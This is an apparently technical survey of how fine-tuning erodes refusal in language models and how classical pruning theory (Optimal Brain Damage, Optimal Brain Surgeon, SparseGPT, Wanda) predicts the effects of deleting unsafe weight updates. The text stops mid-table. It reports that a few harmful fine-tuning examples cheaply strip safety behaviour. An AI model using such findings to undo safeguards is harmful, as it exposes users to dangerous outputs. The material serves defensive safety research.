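# What classical pruning theory predicts about deleting unsafe fine-tuning updates

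## How fine-tuning weakens refusal and what it means to delete an update

A large language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Before release, developers usually give the model safety training, which uses example answers and human preferences to teach it to refuse requests for things like malware or help with fraud. A model with this training is called an aligned model. Users then often fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, to make it better at mathematics, code or customer support. Fine-tuning often weakens refusal as a side effect, even when the user's data contain nothing harmful.

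Some repair methods edit the weights directly after fine-tuning. They find the part of the weight change that seems to have caused the damage and remove it. A few then adjust the remaining weights with formulas developed between 1989 and 1993 to shrink small neural networks. Those formulas depend on assumptions about the network and the data that a fine-tuned language model may or may not meet.

### The erosion of refusal

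Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that fine-tuning weakens refusal in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's commercial model GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, then gave each 330 harmful requests. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of answers with the worst grade from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 50.0% for Llama. The OpenAI run cost less than 20 cents. Harmless data also raised the share, but by less. After one pass over Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama.

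Those models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same effect. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B extra safety training until the models gave no unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests. After they trained all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples, the models gave unsafe answers to between 59.6% and 85.7% of the requests. General knowledge suffered less. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the standard Llama model's score fell by over thirteen points and the standard Qwen model's by under five.

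How much a fine-tune weakens refusal is hard to predict from its dataset. In *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing this damage, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five harmless domains each. Fifteen of the 16 resulting models refused less than before. Fine-tuning on mathematics lowered the refusal rate by at most 5.6 percentage points, while general instructions lowered it by 26 to 44 points. Code lowered it by 0.3 points in Qwen3-4B and by 64.5 points in Llama-3.2-3B.

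The ability to refuse seems to survive fine-tuning. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to zero after a 100-example fine-tune, and starting the answer with an apology cut them from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama variant, though only from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. These results are encouraging for repairing models with small changes, but a correction that needs only ten examples may still change many weights.

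In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked how the weights reach the damaged state. They defined a "danger direction" as the weight change from training a model on harmful answers, and a "safety direction" as the change from a separate run on safety preferences. They then fine-tuned the original model on harmless data and measured at each step how far its accumulated weight change pointed along each direction. With Qwen3-8B and 5,000 harmless examples, movement along the danger direction grew steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. The drift along the danger direction also appeared in the other five pairings of model and dataset.

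A correlation like this could be weak evidence, since anything that grows during training will correlate with anything that declines. Wang and colleagues partly address this by adding only the danger direction to the original weights, and safety fell as they added more. In Qwen3-8B, though, the safety score (higher is safer) fell only from about 5 to 4 while most of the drift built up, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. If refusal does collapse past a threshold, undoing part of the drift could restore much of it in a model just past the threshold and very little in one far beyond it. But on one of the two datasets, Llama-3.1-8B's safety declined fairly evenly.

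### The update and the two losses

Write θ0 for the weights of the aligned model and θ1 for the weights after fine-tuning. The update is the difference,

Δ = θ1 − θ0,

one number for every weight. Many papers call these numbers "delta parameters". In full fine-tuning every weight is free to move, so Δ is as large as the model itself.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common fine-tuning method that trains far fewer numbers than updating every weight directly. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A. Their product is the update, so the new matrix is W0 + BA. If W0 has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 2, B has two columns and A has two rows, and together they hold 49,152 numbers. BA is still the same size as W0, so LoRA can change almost every weight, but the changes aren't independent.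 A method that deletes single entries of BA removes some changes and keeps others that were computed from the same numbers in B and A.

LoRA also slows the weakening of refusal. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 examples, the standard Llama model gave unsafe answers 2.4% of the time with LoRA and 75.4% with full fine-tuning. By 5,000 examples the figures were 44.8% and 71.2%, so the protection depends mostly on how long the training runs.

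Two losses measure the effect of Δ. The task loss is the model's error on the fine-tuning task, usually the average of −log p(correct answer | question). The safety loss is the same quantity for harmful requests, with a safe refusal as the correct answer. Ordinary fine-tuning lowers the task loss but has no term for the safety loss, so the safety loss can rise.

For small updates the size of that rise has a simple form. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, assume that the aligned model is already as good as it can be on the safety data. Moving by Δ then raises the safety loss by approximately

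½ Δᵀ F Δ,

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix built from averaged products of gradients that measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. An update of a given length can therefore do almost nothing or a great deal, depending on where it points. One might expect training on mathematics to miss the few sharp directions by sheer chance, given billions of dimensions. Springer and colleagues prove that it need not. Even if the first steps avoid those directions, the curvature of the task loss can bend the later path into them. The proof needs the idealised starting assumption, or a weaker local version of it, and the formula holds only near θ0. A repair starts from θ1.

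### Deleting is not zeroing

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the aligned model and 0.53 after fine-tuning. Classical pruning sets the weight to zero, a change of 0.53, while deleting the update returns it to 0.50, a change of 0.03. The difference matters most for a large weight that fine-tuning barely changed. Deleting the update then has almost no effect, but pruning the weight may damage an ability the model had before alignment and fine-tuning.

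The literature uses "remove" for both. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*, mark the distinction explicitly and define deletion with a mask m, which is 1 for each update to delete and 0 for each one to keep:

repaired weights = θ0 + (1 − m) ⊙ Δ,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

Much of Δ is not needed for the task. *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023) introduced DARE, a method that deletes a random 90% or even 99% of the updates and keeps task performance comparable. To keep the update the same on average, DARE multiplies each surviving update by 1/(1 − p), where p is the share deleted, so at 90% each survivor grows tenfold. As expected, the damage to safety remains along with the skill. When Wu and colleagues applied DARE to a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on mathematics, its average safety score on harmful requests went from 80.1 to 80.2. A repair can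 therefore delete many updates with little loss in task performance, but it has to select the right ones to restore safety.

### What the scores count

Repair studies rarely judge success by the two losses. They count answers, and four kinds of score recur.

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. A search for stock refusal phrases misses a refusal worded as a polite explanation that steers the user elsewhere, so *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) uses a second language model to classify each response. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Seth and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 79.5% on one benchmark and 22.1% on another for the same medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B.

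Harmfulness is the share of harmful requests that draw an answer which an automatic judge labels unsafe. Papers often call it the attack success rate:

ASR(θ) = (number of unsafe answers) / (number of harmful requests).

The refusal rate and the share of answers a judge flags as harmful need not add up to 100%, because some answers are neither refusals nor flagged. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tested an aligned model that refused 71.1% of harmful English requests. The judge flagged 6.9% of its answers, which leaves at least 22% in neither group. Judges also make mistakes, sometimes large ones.

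Task skill is accuracy on a test of what the user wanted the model to learn, such as GSM8K's school math problems, or a judge's grade when no single answer is right.

The last score is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. It is needed because a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe on the first two scores. The usual test is *XSTest* (2023), which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast.

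### Between the two endpoints

Setting every entry of the mask to 1 returns exactly θ0, the aligned model, with its refusals intact and none of the new skill. With LoRA, this is a single subtraction of BA. Setting every entry to 0 returns θ1, which keeps everything fine-tuning taught and all of the damage. Theory is needed only to choose a mask between these two extremes, because there are 2ⁿ possible masks for n changed weights, too many to test more than a tiny fraction.

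The simplest way to move between the endpoints is to shrink all of Δ by the same factor. Nikkumbh and colleagues did this with Tiny Aya Global, a 3.35-billion-parameter multilingual model they had fine-tuned on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. The damage was most visible in Korean, where the judge had flagged 5.2% of the aligned model's answers to harmful requests.

| Weight change applied | Rise in flagged Korean answers (points) | Change in task score (scale of 1 to 7) |
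|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 Δ | +3.8 | −0.08 |
| 0.5 Δ | +5.5 | −0.24 |
| 0.75 Δ | +9.3 | −0.32 |
| Δ (fine-tuned model) | +14.1 | −0.38 |
| Random change as large as Δ, two draws | +0.3 and −0.3 | +0.02 and +0.04 |

The rows for random changes are the most useful because those changes moved the weights as far as fine-tuning did but caused no detectable harm. The damage therefore comes from the direction of Δ, so a method that could isolate the harmful part would have something to find. In the other rows, harm rises fairly evenly as the update is scaled up, without the sudden jump seen in Qwen3-8B during training, but a scaled-down update is not equivalent to an earlier point in training. The absolute figures are probably somewhat too high, since native Korean readers who didn't know which model had written each answer confirmed a rise only about 40% to 75% as large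 as the one the judge measured.

This fine-tune also made the model slightly worse at the task it was trained on, so the table cannot show a tradeoff between skill and safety. A second fine-tune, on news summaries, did improve performance on its task, and the rate of flagged Korean answers still rose by 4.5 points.

The trade-off between safety and task accuracy is clearer in *TRACE* (2026), which tests RESTA, an older repair that adds a fixed safety vector to all the weights. Increasing the vector's strength raised the safety rate of a maliciously fine-tuned model from 10.5% to 74.4%, but over the same range it lowered the task accuracy of a harmlessly fine-tuned model from 50.4% to 6.3%. Because these are two different models, the figures apply to a provider who must choose one strength for every customer. Selective deletion is an attempt to avoid the accuracy loss that a uniform correction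 can cause.

Deleting part of Δ may restore refusal, or the harmful change may be spread too widely for any modest deletion to remove it. The choice of which updates to delete relies on a saliency, an estimate of how much a loss would rise if one weight or update were removed, and this estimate can be wrong.

Deleting updates can hurt performance on the fine-tuning task, so some methods compensate by adjusting the remaining weights to recover it. If the deleted updates contributed to both task performance and harmful behavior, this compensation may also restore the harmful behavior.

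The third question is whether the model loses abilities that nobody measured. Seth and colleagues found that one repair method, SCRUB, reduced a model's GSM8K score to zero. They detected this because they tested mathematics as well as refusal. A study that reports only refusal and one task score would miss a similar loss in any other ability.

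## The classical theory of deleting weights and adjusting the rest

Researchers first pruned neural networks to make them generalise better. A network with too many weights for its training data tends to fit the noise, and removing some weights can lower its error on new examples. The simplest rule removes the smallest weights first, but deleting a small weight can still raise the loss a lot. Testing every deletion separately is accurate but far too slow. A Taylor expansion of the loss gives a faster estimate of each deletion's effect.

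Let E be the loss, w the weights of a trained network and δ a change to those weights. Then

E(w + δ) − E(w) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order and higher.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of the loss along each weight, and H is the Hessian. Its diagonal entry h_qq is the curvature along weight q alone. An off-diagonal entry h_ij measures how much the slope along weight i changes when weight j moves.

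### Optimal Brain Damage

In 1989 Le Cun, Denker and Solla turned this expansion into a pruning rule, *Optimal Brain Damage*, by making three assumptions:

- Training has converged. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so the term gᵀδ disappears.
- The loss is quadratic near that minimum, so the higher-order terms disappear too.
- The Hessian is diagonal, so the cost of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate costs.

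Deleting weight q means changing it by −w_q. Its saliency is therefore

½ · h_qq · w_q².

A weight of 0.1 with curvature 100 has a saliency of 0.5. A weight of 1 with curvature 0.1 is ten times larger but has a saliency of only 0.05.

Le Cun and colleagues made the diagonal assumption to save computation. Their network for reading handwritten digits had about 2,600 adjustable weights, so its full Hessian had some 6.5 million entries. Computing the diagonal alone takes about as much work as computing a gradient. They deleted weights in order of saliency and compared the predicted loss with the actual loss. The two agreed for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted, partly because the neglected off-diagonal terms matter more as deletions accumulate. With retraining, they could delete 60% of the weights and keep almost the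 same performance on both training and test data.

They also tried random deletion, which did so much damage that they could not plot the results on the same graph. DARE's random deletion of 90% of fine-tuning updates does far less damage, probably in large part because the updates are much smaller than the weights.

### Optimal Brain Surgeon

In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, the paper that introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, Hassibi and Stork dropped the assumption that the Hessian is diagonal. In every problem they had examined, many off-diagonal entries were about as large as the diagonal ones. They kept the whole matrix and adjusted the remaining weights to offset each deletion.

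The derivation is short. Write e_q for the vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere.

1. Deleting weight q imposes the constraint e_qᵀδ + w_q = 0. Many changes δ satisfy it, and the best one has the smallest cost ½ δᵀHδ.
2. A Lagrange multiplier λ combines the cost and the constraint into one expression: L = ½ δᵀHδ + λ(e_qᵀδ + w_q).
3. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives Hδ + λe_q = 0, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_q.
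4. Putting this δ back into the constraint gives λ = w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq, where [H⁻¹]_qq is the q-th diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian.

The best change to the weights is therefore

δ = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · H⁻¹e_q,

and substituting it into the cost gives the new saliency,

½ · w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq.

Entry q of δ equals −w_q, which deletes the weight, and the other entries adjust the remaining weights to compensate. If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq equals 1/h_qq, the compensation is zero, and the formula reduces to Optimal Brain Damage.

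Two weights are enough to see the effect. Suppose the task loss has the Hessian H = [[1, 0.9],[0.9, 1]] and the first weight equals 1. The large off-diagonal entry means that raising either weight has nearly the same effect on the output. Deleting the first weight and leaving the second alone costs ½ · 1 · 1² = 0.5. For the compensated deletion we need the inverse:

H⁻¹ = (1/0.19) · [[1, −0.9],[−0.9, 1]].

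The inverse Hessian entry [H⁻¹]_11 is 1/0.19, so deleting the first weight raises the loss by ½ · 0.19 = 0.095, with δ = (−1, +0.9). The second weight rises by 0.9, which avoids 81% of the increase that deletion alone would cause. If the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian were 0, the second weight would not move and the loss would rise by 0.5. These numbers describe the task loss. Harmful requests may give a different Hessian, on which the same +0.9 could have a different effect.

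Hassibi and Stork point out that the constraint can fix the deleted weight at any constant, not just zero. Replacing w_q with Δ_q throughout gives the formulas for deleting a fine-tuning update. The predicted increase in loss grows with the square of the change, so for the weight that moved from 0.50 to 0.53, setting it to zero raises the loss about 312 times as much as deleting the update, given the same curvature.

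### The original experiments

Hassibi and Stork first tested Optimal Brain Surgeon on a nine-weight network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In the network they illustrate, magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight. After Optimal Brain Surgeon adjusted the remaining weights, its network had zero error without any retraining. The other two networks could not compute XOR even after retraining. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes deleted the right weight, while Optimal Brain Surgeon always did.

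The MONK's problems are three artificial classification tasks from a 1991 comparison of learning algorithms. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the networks for these tasks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with no loss of accuracy on training or test data. It also cut NETtalk, a network that learns to pronounce English text, from 5,546 weights to 1,560, with one round of retraining partway through. Test error fell from 5,259 to 4,701.

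These networks were small enough for a full inverse Hessian, but Hassibi and Stork still approximated the Hessian. They dropped the part that depends on the network's remaining errors, which leaves an average of products of gradients. With a cross-entropy loss, the usual one for language models, this gives the Fisher information, the matrix Springer and colleagues use to estimate the damage from an update.

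Dropping that part also changes the goal of compensation. In a 1993 follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues explain that the method tries to keep the network's outputs close to their existing values, even if other outputs would be better. Retraining instead moves the outputs back towards the training data, including its noise.

They compared the two methods on an artificial problem with overlapping classes, using networks of 64 weights. Optimal Brain Damage retrained for 60 passes over the data after each deletion, and its test error moved erratically and rose on average. Optimal Brain Surgeon did no retraining, and its test error fell steadily until it had removed 22 weights. On a real task, controlling the voltage in a photocopier, both methods cut a network from 65 weights to 34. The error went from 0.0124 to 0.012 with Optimal Brain Surgeon and to 0.023 with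 Optimal Brain Damage.

Hassibi and colleagues conclude that retraining a heavily pruned network can reintroduce noise. That is plausible, but the two methods also delete different weights, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from retraining and how much from deleting the wrong weights. Optimal Brain Surgeon's training error also rose sharply after 24 deletions, perhaps because the quadratic approximation no longer held.

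### Deleting many weights together

The formulas so far delete one weight. Kurtic, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *The Optimal BERT Surgeon*, derive the version for a group Q by giving each deleted weight its own constraint and its own Lagrange multiplier. The result has the same shape as before:

saliency of the group = ½ · w_Qᵀ ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹ w_Q

δ = −[H⁻¹]_:Q ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹ w_Q

Here w_Q contains the deleted weights, [H⁻¹]_QQ is the block of the inverse Hessian with rows and columns in Q, and [H⁻¹]_:Q contains the full columns for Q.

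The group saliency is usually different from the sum of the single saliencies. If the second weight in the two-weight example also equals 1, deleting either weight alone without compensation raises the loss by 0.5. These increases add up to 1.0, but deleting both weights raises the loss by 1.9. The extra 0.9 is the cross term w_1 · h_12 · w_2. The compensated scores are much further off. They are 0.095 each and add up to 0.19, a tenth of the actual increase, because each is calculated with the other weight still present and adjusted to compensate.

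The error can also go the other way. If the second weight is −1, the two contributions nearly cancel, and deleting both weights raises the loss by only 0.1. *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon* (Yu, Serra and colleagues, 2022) bases a pruning method on such cancellations. The method starts with a set of weights to delete and keeps swapping them for weights outside the set as long as this lowers the joint estimate appreciably.

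Deleting weights in sequence gives the correct total increase in loss if every step uses the updated weights and an updated inverse Hessian. After the first deletion in the example, the second weight has grown to 1.9. Deleting it then raises the loss by ½ · 1.9² = 1.805, and 0.095 + 1.805 = 1.9. This works for any set of weights already chosen, but finding the best set is much harder. Wu, Modoranu and colleagues (2024) note in *The Iterative Optimal Brain Surgeon* that the problem is NP-hard even when the loss is exactly quadratic, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Kurtic and colleagues simplify the problem by accounting for correlations within small groups of weights and ignoring those between groups.

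Frantar, Singh and Alistarh (2022), in *Optimal Brain Compression*, tested how much the updating matters in practice by pruning BERT, an early language model, to use two, three or four times less computation. The older method, L-OBS, applies the Optimal Brain Surgeon formulas to each layer but chooses all the deletions from a single Hessian computation. Their own method, ExactOBS, deletes one weight at a time and updates everything after each deletion. The scores are for answering questions about a text, and the unpruned model scored 88.5.

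| Method | 2× less computation | 3× | 4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights first | 65.6 | 12.5 | 9.2 |
| L-OBS (one Hessian computation) | 77.7 | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| ExactOBS (updated after each deletion) | 87.8 | 85.9 | 82.1 |

The fixed scores still work better than magnitude under light pruning but worse under heavier pruning, even though they contain far more information about the loss.

### Matching the outputs of each layer

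A model with 7 billion weights would have a Hessian with about 49 billion billion entries. Methods for language models avoid it by giving each layer a loss of its own. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices that multiply a layer's inputs, so Frantar and colleagues run calibration examples through the model, record the inputs X to a matrix W, and look for a pruned matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖².

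Each row of W produces one output. Changing a row by δ changes that output by δᵀX across the calibration data, and the squared size of the change is δᵀXXᵀδ. Setting this equal to ½ δᵀHδ gives

H = 2XXᵀ.

This loss is exactly quadratic, and it starts at its minimum of zero, where its slope is also zero. The assumptions behind Optimal Brain Surgeon therefore hold exactly, and its formulas give the true error that a deletion causes in the layer's output. That error only approximates the effect on the model's final answers, because later layers can amplify or cancel it.

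Each entry of H is twice the summed product of two inputs, so H doesn't depend on the weights or the correct answers. Inputs that tend to be large together get a large off-diagonal entry. In the two-weight example, 0.9 would be how closely the two inputs track each other. Compensation moves the lost contribution onto surviving inputs that correlate with the deleted one, as *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) also describes. Compensation for the same layer will therefore differ between calibration sets with different correlations.

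The formula is designed to preserve the layer's existing output, desirable or not. If a model has learned harmful behaviour in fine-tuning and the calibration data elicit it, the formula is set up to preserve that behaviour too.

*A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) compared this way of matching outputs with retraining through a form of LoRA, using pruned versions of LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Both approaches reached essentially the same accuracy, but matching layer outputs needed only 1/64 as many examples. This doesn't confirm the 1993 claim about noise, since retraining did no harm here.

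### How SparseGPT works through a matrix

ExactOBS is too slow for the largest models. Every row of a matrix starts with the same Hessian, but once the rows have lost different weights, each needs its own inverse. Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, found a way for the rows to keep sharing. For each matrix, the method proceeds as follows:

1. It computes XXᵀ from 128 passages of web text, each 2,048 tokens long, adds a small damping term and inverts the result.
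2. It takes the first 128 columns and scores their weights by w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq. The lowest-scoring share, for example half, will go.
3. It moves through these columns from left to right. Wherever it deletes a weight, it compensates only with weights further to the right in the same row.
4. After the last column of the block it applies the accumulated changes to the rest of the matrix, then scores the next 128 columns using their new values.

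Because columns to the left never change again, every row needs the same sequence of inverses, and one calculation serves them all. (Frantar and Alistarh write H as XXᵀ and leave out the factor ½, which affects neither the order of deletion nor the compensation.)

Scoring weights in blocks of a few hundred columns gave clearly better results than scoring one column at a time or nearly the whole matrix at once. Scoring one column at a time would force the method to delete the same share of weights from every column, including those that multiply unusually important inputs. Scoring nearly the whole matrix at once would ignore how compensation changes the weights as pruning proceeds.

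SparseGPT's shortcut of freezing columns increases the error, since weights near the right edge have few neighbours left to compensate for them. In the first half of a 2.7-billion-weight model, the error in the layer outputs was on average about 20% higher than with exact compensation for the same deletions. *ROSE* (2026) tries to reduce this extra error by reordering the columns. In *Thanos*, Ilin and Richtarik (2025) instead solve jointly for several deletions within a row, arguing that separate changes do not add up to the best joint change. For a fixed set of deletions, sequential updates would reach the same answer if every surviving weight could still be adjusted, so the gain from joint solving probably comes from recovering accuracy that SparseGPT loses by freezing columns.

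The method worked very well for its original purpose. Frantar and Alistarh deleted half of OPT-175B's 175 billion weights in about four hours on one graphics processor. The model's perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 8.35 to 8.21. Deleting the smallest weights instead raised it to about 43,000. Later methods such as *SpenseGPT* (2026), which speeds up pruned models, still use the same saliency and compensation.

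Five runs with different random passages gave nearly identical perplexities on a smaller model, which is good evidence that 128 passages are enough to represent general web text. But all five samples came from the same source, so the runs provide no evidence that the method protects abilities rarely exercised by text from that source.

### Why the Hessian needs damping

The compensation formula requires the inverse of XXᵀ, which doesn't exist if there are too few calibration examples, if an input is always zero, or if some inputs are exact linear combinations of others. SparseGPT therefore adds λ, equal to 1% of the average diagonal entry, to each diagonal entry. Values from 0.1% to 10% worked about equally well.

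Damping penalizes large changes to the weights. In the two-weight example, a λ of 0.01 reduces the compensation from 0.900 to about 0.891. Hassibi and Stork used a similar constant and noted that smaller changes also keep the network in the region where the quadratic approximation is accurate. If λ is very large, it outweighs the data, the compensation shrinks almost to zero, and the saliency ranks weights by size alone.

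Damping does not add information missing from the calibration data. If an input is zero throughout the calibration set, a weight that multiplies it has a saliency of only ½ · λ · w_q². Deleting that weight therefore appears to have almost no effect, however much the weight matters on other text.

### The Wanda score

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced a much cheaper score called Wanda. For the weight that connects input j to output i, it is

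|W_ij| · ‖X_j‖,

the size of the weight times the overall size of its input on the calibration data. They derive it from the SparseGPT score by setting the damping to zero and keeping only the diagonal of XXᵀ. The inverse of a diagonal matrix just inverts each entry, so 1/[H⁻¹]_jj becomes ‖X_j‖² and the score becomes W_ij² · ‖X_j‖², the square of Wanda's. Squaring does not change the ranking.

This score applies Optimal Brain Damage to one layer's output instead of the whole network's loss. It is exact when a single weight is deleted and the others are not adjusted. For several deletions it leaves out all the cross terms, so in the example with two weights of 1 it gives a total error of 1.0 instead of 1.9. Wanda ranks weights within each row, deletes the lowest-scoring share and leaves the rest unchanged. The repair method Antidote later used the same score to locate harmful weights.

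Despite these omissions, Wanda nearly matched SparseGPT when both deleted half the weights of LLaMA-7B. Perplexity rose from 5.68 to 7.26 with Wanda and to 7.22 with SparseGPT, compared with 17.29 when the smallest weights were deleted. Computing the scores took about half a second with Wanda and 203 seconds with SparseGPT. Wanda also needs less data, since the size of each input is easier to estimate than a full inverse matrix. With a single calibration passage, its perplexity was 7.66.

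Sun and colleagues then added compensation to Wanda. At 50% deletion, this raised perplexity slightly, from 7.26 to 7.32. At 70%, it lowered perplexity from 84.50 to 29.65, but the model was still badly damaged. Compensation therefore helps most after heavy deletion, where scores computed one weight at a time are also least reliable.

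## Five predictions for deleted fine-tuning updates

The classical formulas describe deleting weights from a trained network while protecting one loss. Repairing a fine-tuned model involves two losses, because the edit should lower the safety loss without raising the task loss much. Putting both losses into the formulas gives five predictions about the effects of a repair. The derivation uses only those formulas and some linear algebra. It is not a published theorem, and parts of it depend on approximations that can fail when the update is large.

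### From weights to updates

Call the set of deleted updates U and the set of kept updates R. Deletion returns the weights in U to their values in the aligned model, so those weights change by −Δ_U. The weights in R change by an amount c, which is zero if the method doesn't compensate. The whole edit is

δ = (−Δ_U, c).

A compensating method chooses c to minimise the rise in task loss, ½ δᵀHδ, with H computed on task data. The group formula of Optimal Brain Surgeon gives the answer, with updates in place of weights. Written in blocks of H, it is

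c = H_RR⁻¹H_RU Δ_U,

where H_RR contains the entries with rows and columns in R, and H_RU those with rows in R and columns in U. In the two-weight example, with 0.9 as the off-diagonal entry of H, deleting an update of Δ_1 = 1 raises the second weight by 0.9, as before.

Harmful requests play no part in choosing c. Their effect appears only in the safety loss S. Write g for the slope of S at the fine-tuned model and K for its Hessian there. Then

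S(θ1 + δ) − S(θ1) ≈ gᵀδ + ½ δᵀKδ.

### Prediction 1: the direction of a deletion matters before curvature does

Optimal Brain Surgeon drops the slope term on the assumption that training has brought the network to a minimum. This assumption is reasonable for the task loss at θ1, which fine-tuning has just minimised, but not for the safety loss, which ordinary fine-tuning does not optimise.

The slope of the safety loss can be close to zero at θ0. Springer and colleagues get a slope of exactly zero by assuming the aligned model is optimal on safety data. Guo and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining the loss as the divergence from the aligned model's own answers. That divergence is zero at θ0 and never negative, so θ0 is a minimum regardless of the answers' quality. If the loss instead measures the error in giving safe refusals, the assumption is probably not quite true of released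 models. For example, the standard Llama-3.1-8B answered 6.2% of Guo and colleagues' harmful requests unsafely before they gave it extra safety training.

Suppose the aligned model does sit at a minimum and K is the same everywhere. Fine-tuning then raises the safety loss by ½ ΔᵀKΔ and leaves a slope of g = KΔ. Deleting the whole update means δ = −Δ, which gives

−ΔᵀKΔ + ½ ΔᵀKΔ = −½ ΔᵀKΔ.

Deleting the update exactly undoes the damage. Without the slope term, the formula predicts that returning to the aligned model will *raise* the safety loss by ½ ΔᵀKΔ, when it actually lowers the loss by that amount.

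The slope matters most for small edits, because the slope term grows in proportion to the size of the edit, while the curvature term grows with the square of that size. For an edit that moves a tenth of the way back to θ0, the slope term is 20 times as large as the curvature term. For a full deletion it is only twice as large, so curvature still matters.

A curvature score can still sometimes rank updates correctly. If K is diagonal, deleting the updates with the highest curvature saliency on safety data helps most. A method would then have to delete the highest-scoring updates first, whereas classical pruning starts with the lowest.

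There is good indirect evidence that the slope exists. Ten safety examples were enough to restore refusal after a 100-example fine-tune, and gradient-based training could hardly have done that without a direction that lowered the loss.

*Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (Tran, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a close precedent from pruning research, bounds how much pruning can raise the loss for one group within a dataset. The bound has a slope term as well as a curvature term because a minimum of the total loss need not be a minimum for each group. With two groups, the slopes there, weighted by group size, must cancel, so the smaller group has the steeper slope.

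One study pruned an image network trained to classify people's ethnicity from photographs. Accuracy dropped sharply for a group that made up 7% of the images but held steady or rose for the group that made up 42%. Harmful requests are an extreme case of a small group, since an ordinary fine-tuning dataset contains none. But the bound uses only the gradient's magnitude, and a repair also depends on its direction.

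*WoodFisher* (Singh and Alistarh, 2020) added the slope term to a pruning method for image networks. The term improved accuracy and made it possible to prune networks that had not finished training.

A simple experiment could refute Prediction 1 by doubling the selected updates instead of deleting them. Doubling moves the same weights equally far in the opposite direction. If the prediction is right, small steps in the two directions should have opposite effects on the safety loss, whereas a negligible slope should make both edits change it by about the same amount.

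### Prediction 2: compensation can restore the deleted behaviour

Deleting an update changes a layer's output on both task data and harmful requests. Compensation is meant to cancel the change on task data. Prediction 2 is that compensation also cancels the change on harmful requests, to the extent that those requests produce the same correlations among activations as the task data.

Take one output of a linear layer, with input x. The edit changes this output by −Δ_Uᵀx_U + cᵀx_R. Substituting the formula for c gives

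change in output = −Δ_Uᵀ(x_U − H_UR H_RR⁻¹ x_R).

The layer's Hessian is 2XXᵀ, so H_UR H_RR⁻¹ gives the least-squares coefficients for predicting the inputs in U from the inputs in R on task data. The bracket is the error of that prediction. The repair therefore survives only through the part of x_U that a linear fit to task data does not predict from x_R.

In the two-weight example, the fit predicts that x_1 will be 0.9 times x_2. Deleting Δ_1 = 1 should lower the output by 1 on any harmful input with x_1 = 1. The actual change depends on x_2:

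| Harmful input x | Predicted x_1 | Change from deletion alone | Change with compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.9) | 0.81 | −1 | −0.19 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, −0.9) | −0.81 | −1 | −1.81 |

In the top row, the harmful input looks like task data, and compensation undoes 81% of the repair. In the middle row, the second input is inactive, so raising its weight does nothing. In the bottom row, compensation adds to the deletion's effect and pushes the output well past its intended value, which might produce extra refusals or just damage the answer.

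Real harmful requests would be a mixture of such cases. Suppose each input has an average square of 1 on harmful requests, and the average product of the two inputs is ρ. The average squared change in output is then 1.81 − 1.8ρ, compared with 1 for deletion alone. Compensation weakens the repair on this measure whenever ρ exceeds 0.45. That is half the correlation in the task data, so compensation can do harm even when harmful requests don't closely match the task data.

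Pruning results suggest that compensation recovers the abilities represented in its calibration data. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted 60% of LLaMA-3.1-8B's weights, once with Wanda, which leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and once with SparseGPT, which adjusts them to compensate. The table shows the percentage of the original model's scores that each pruned model kept.

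| Calibration data | General, Wanda | General, SparseGPT | Code, Wanda | Code, SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 41.7 | 60.7 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
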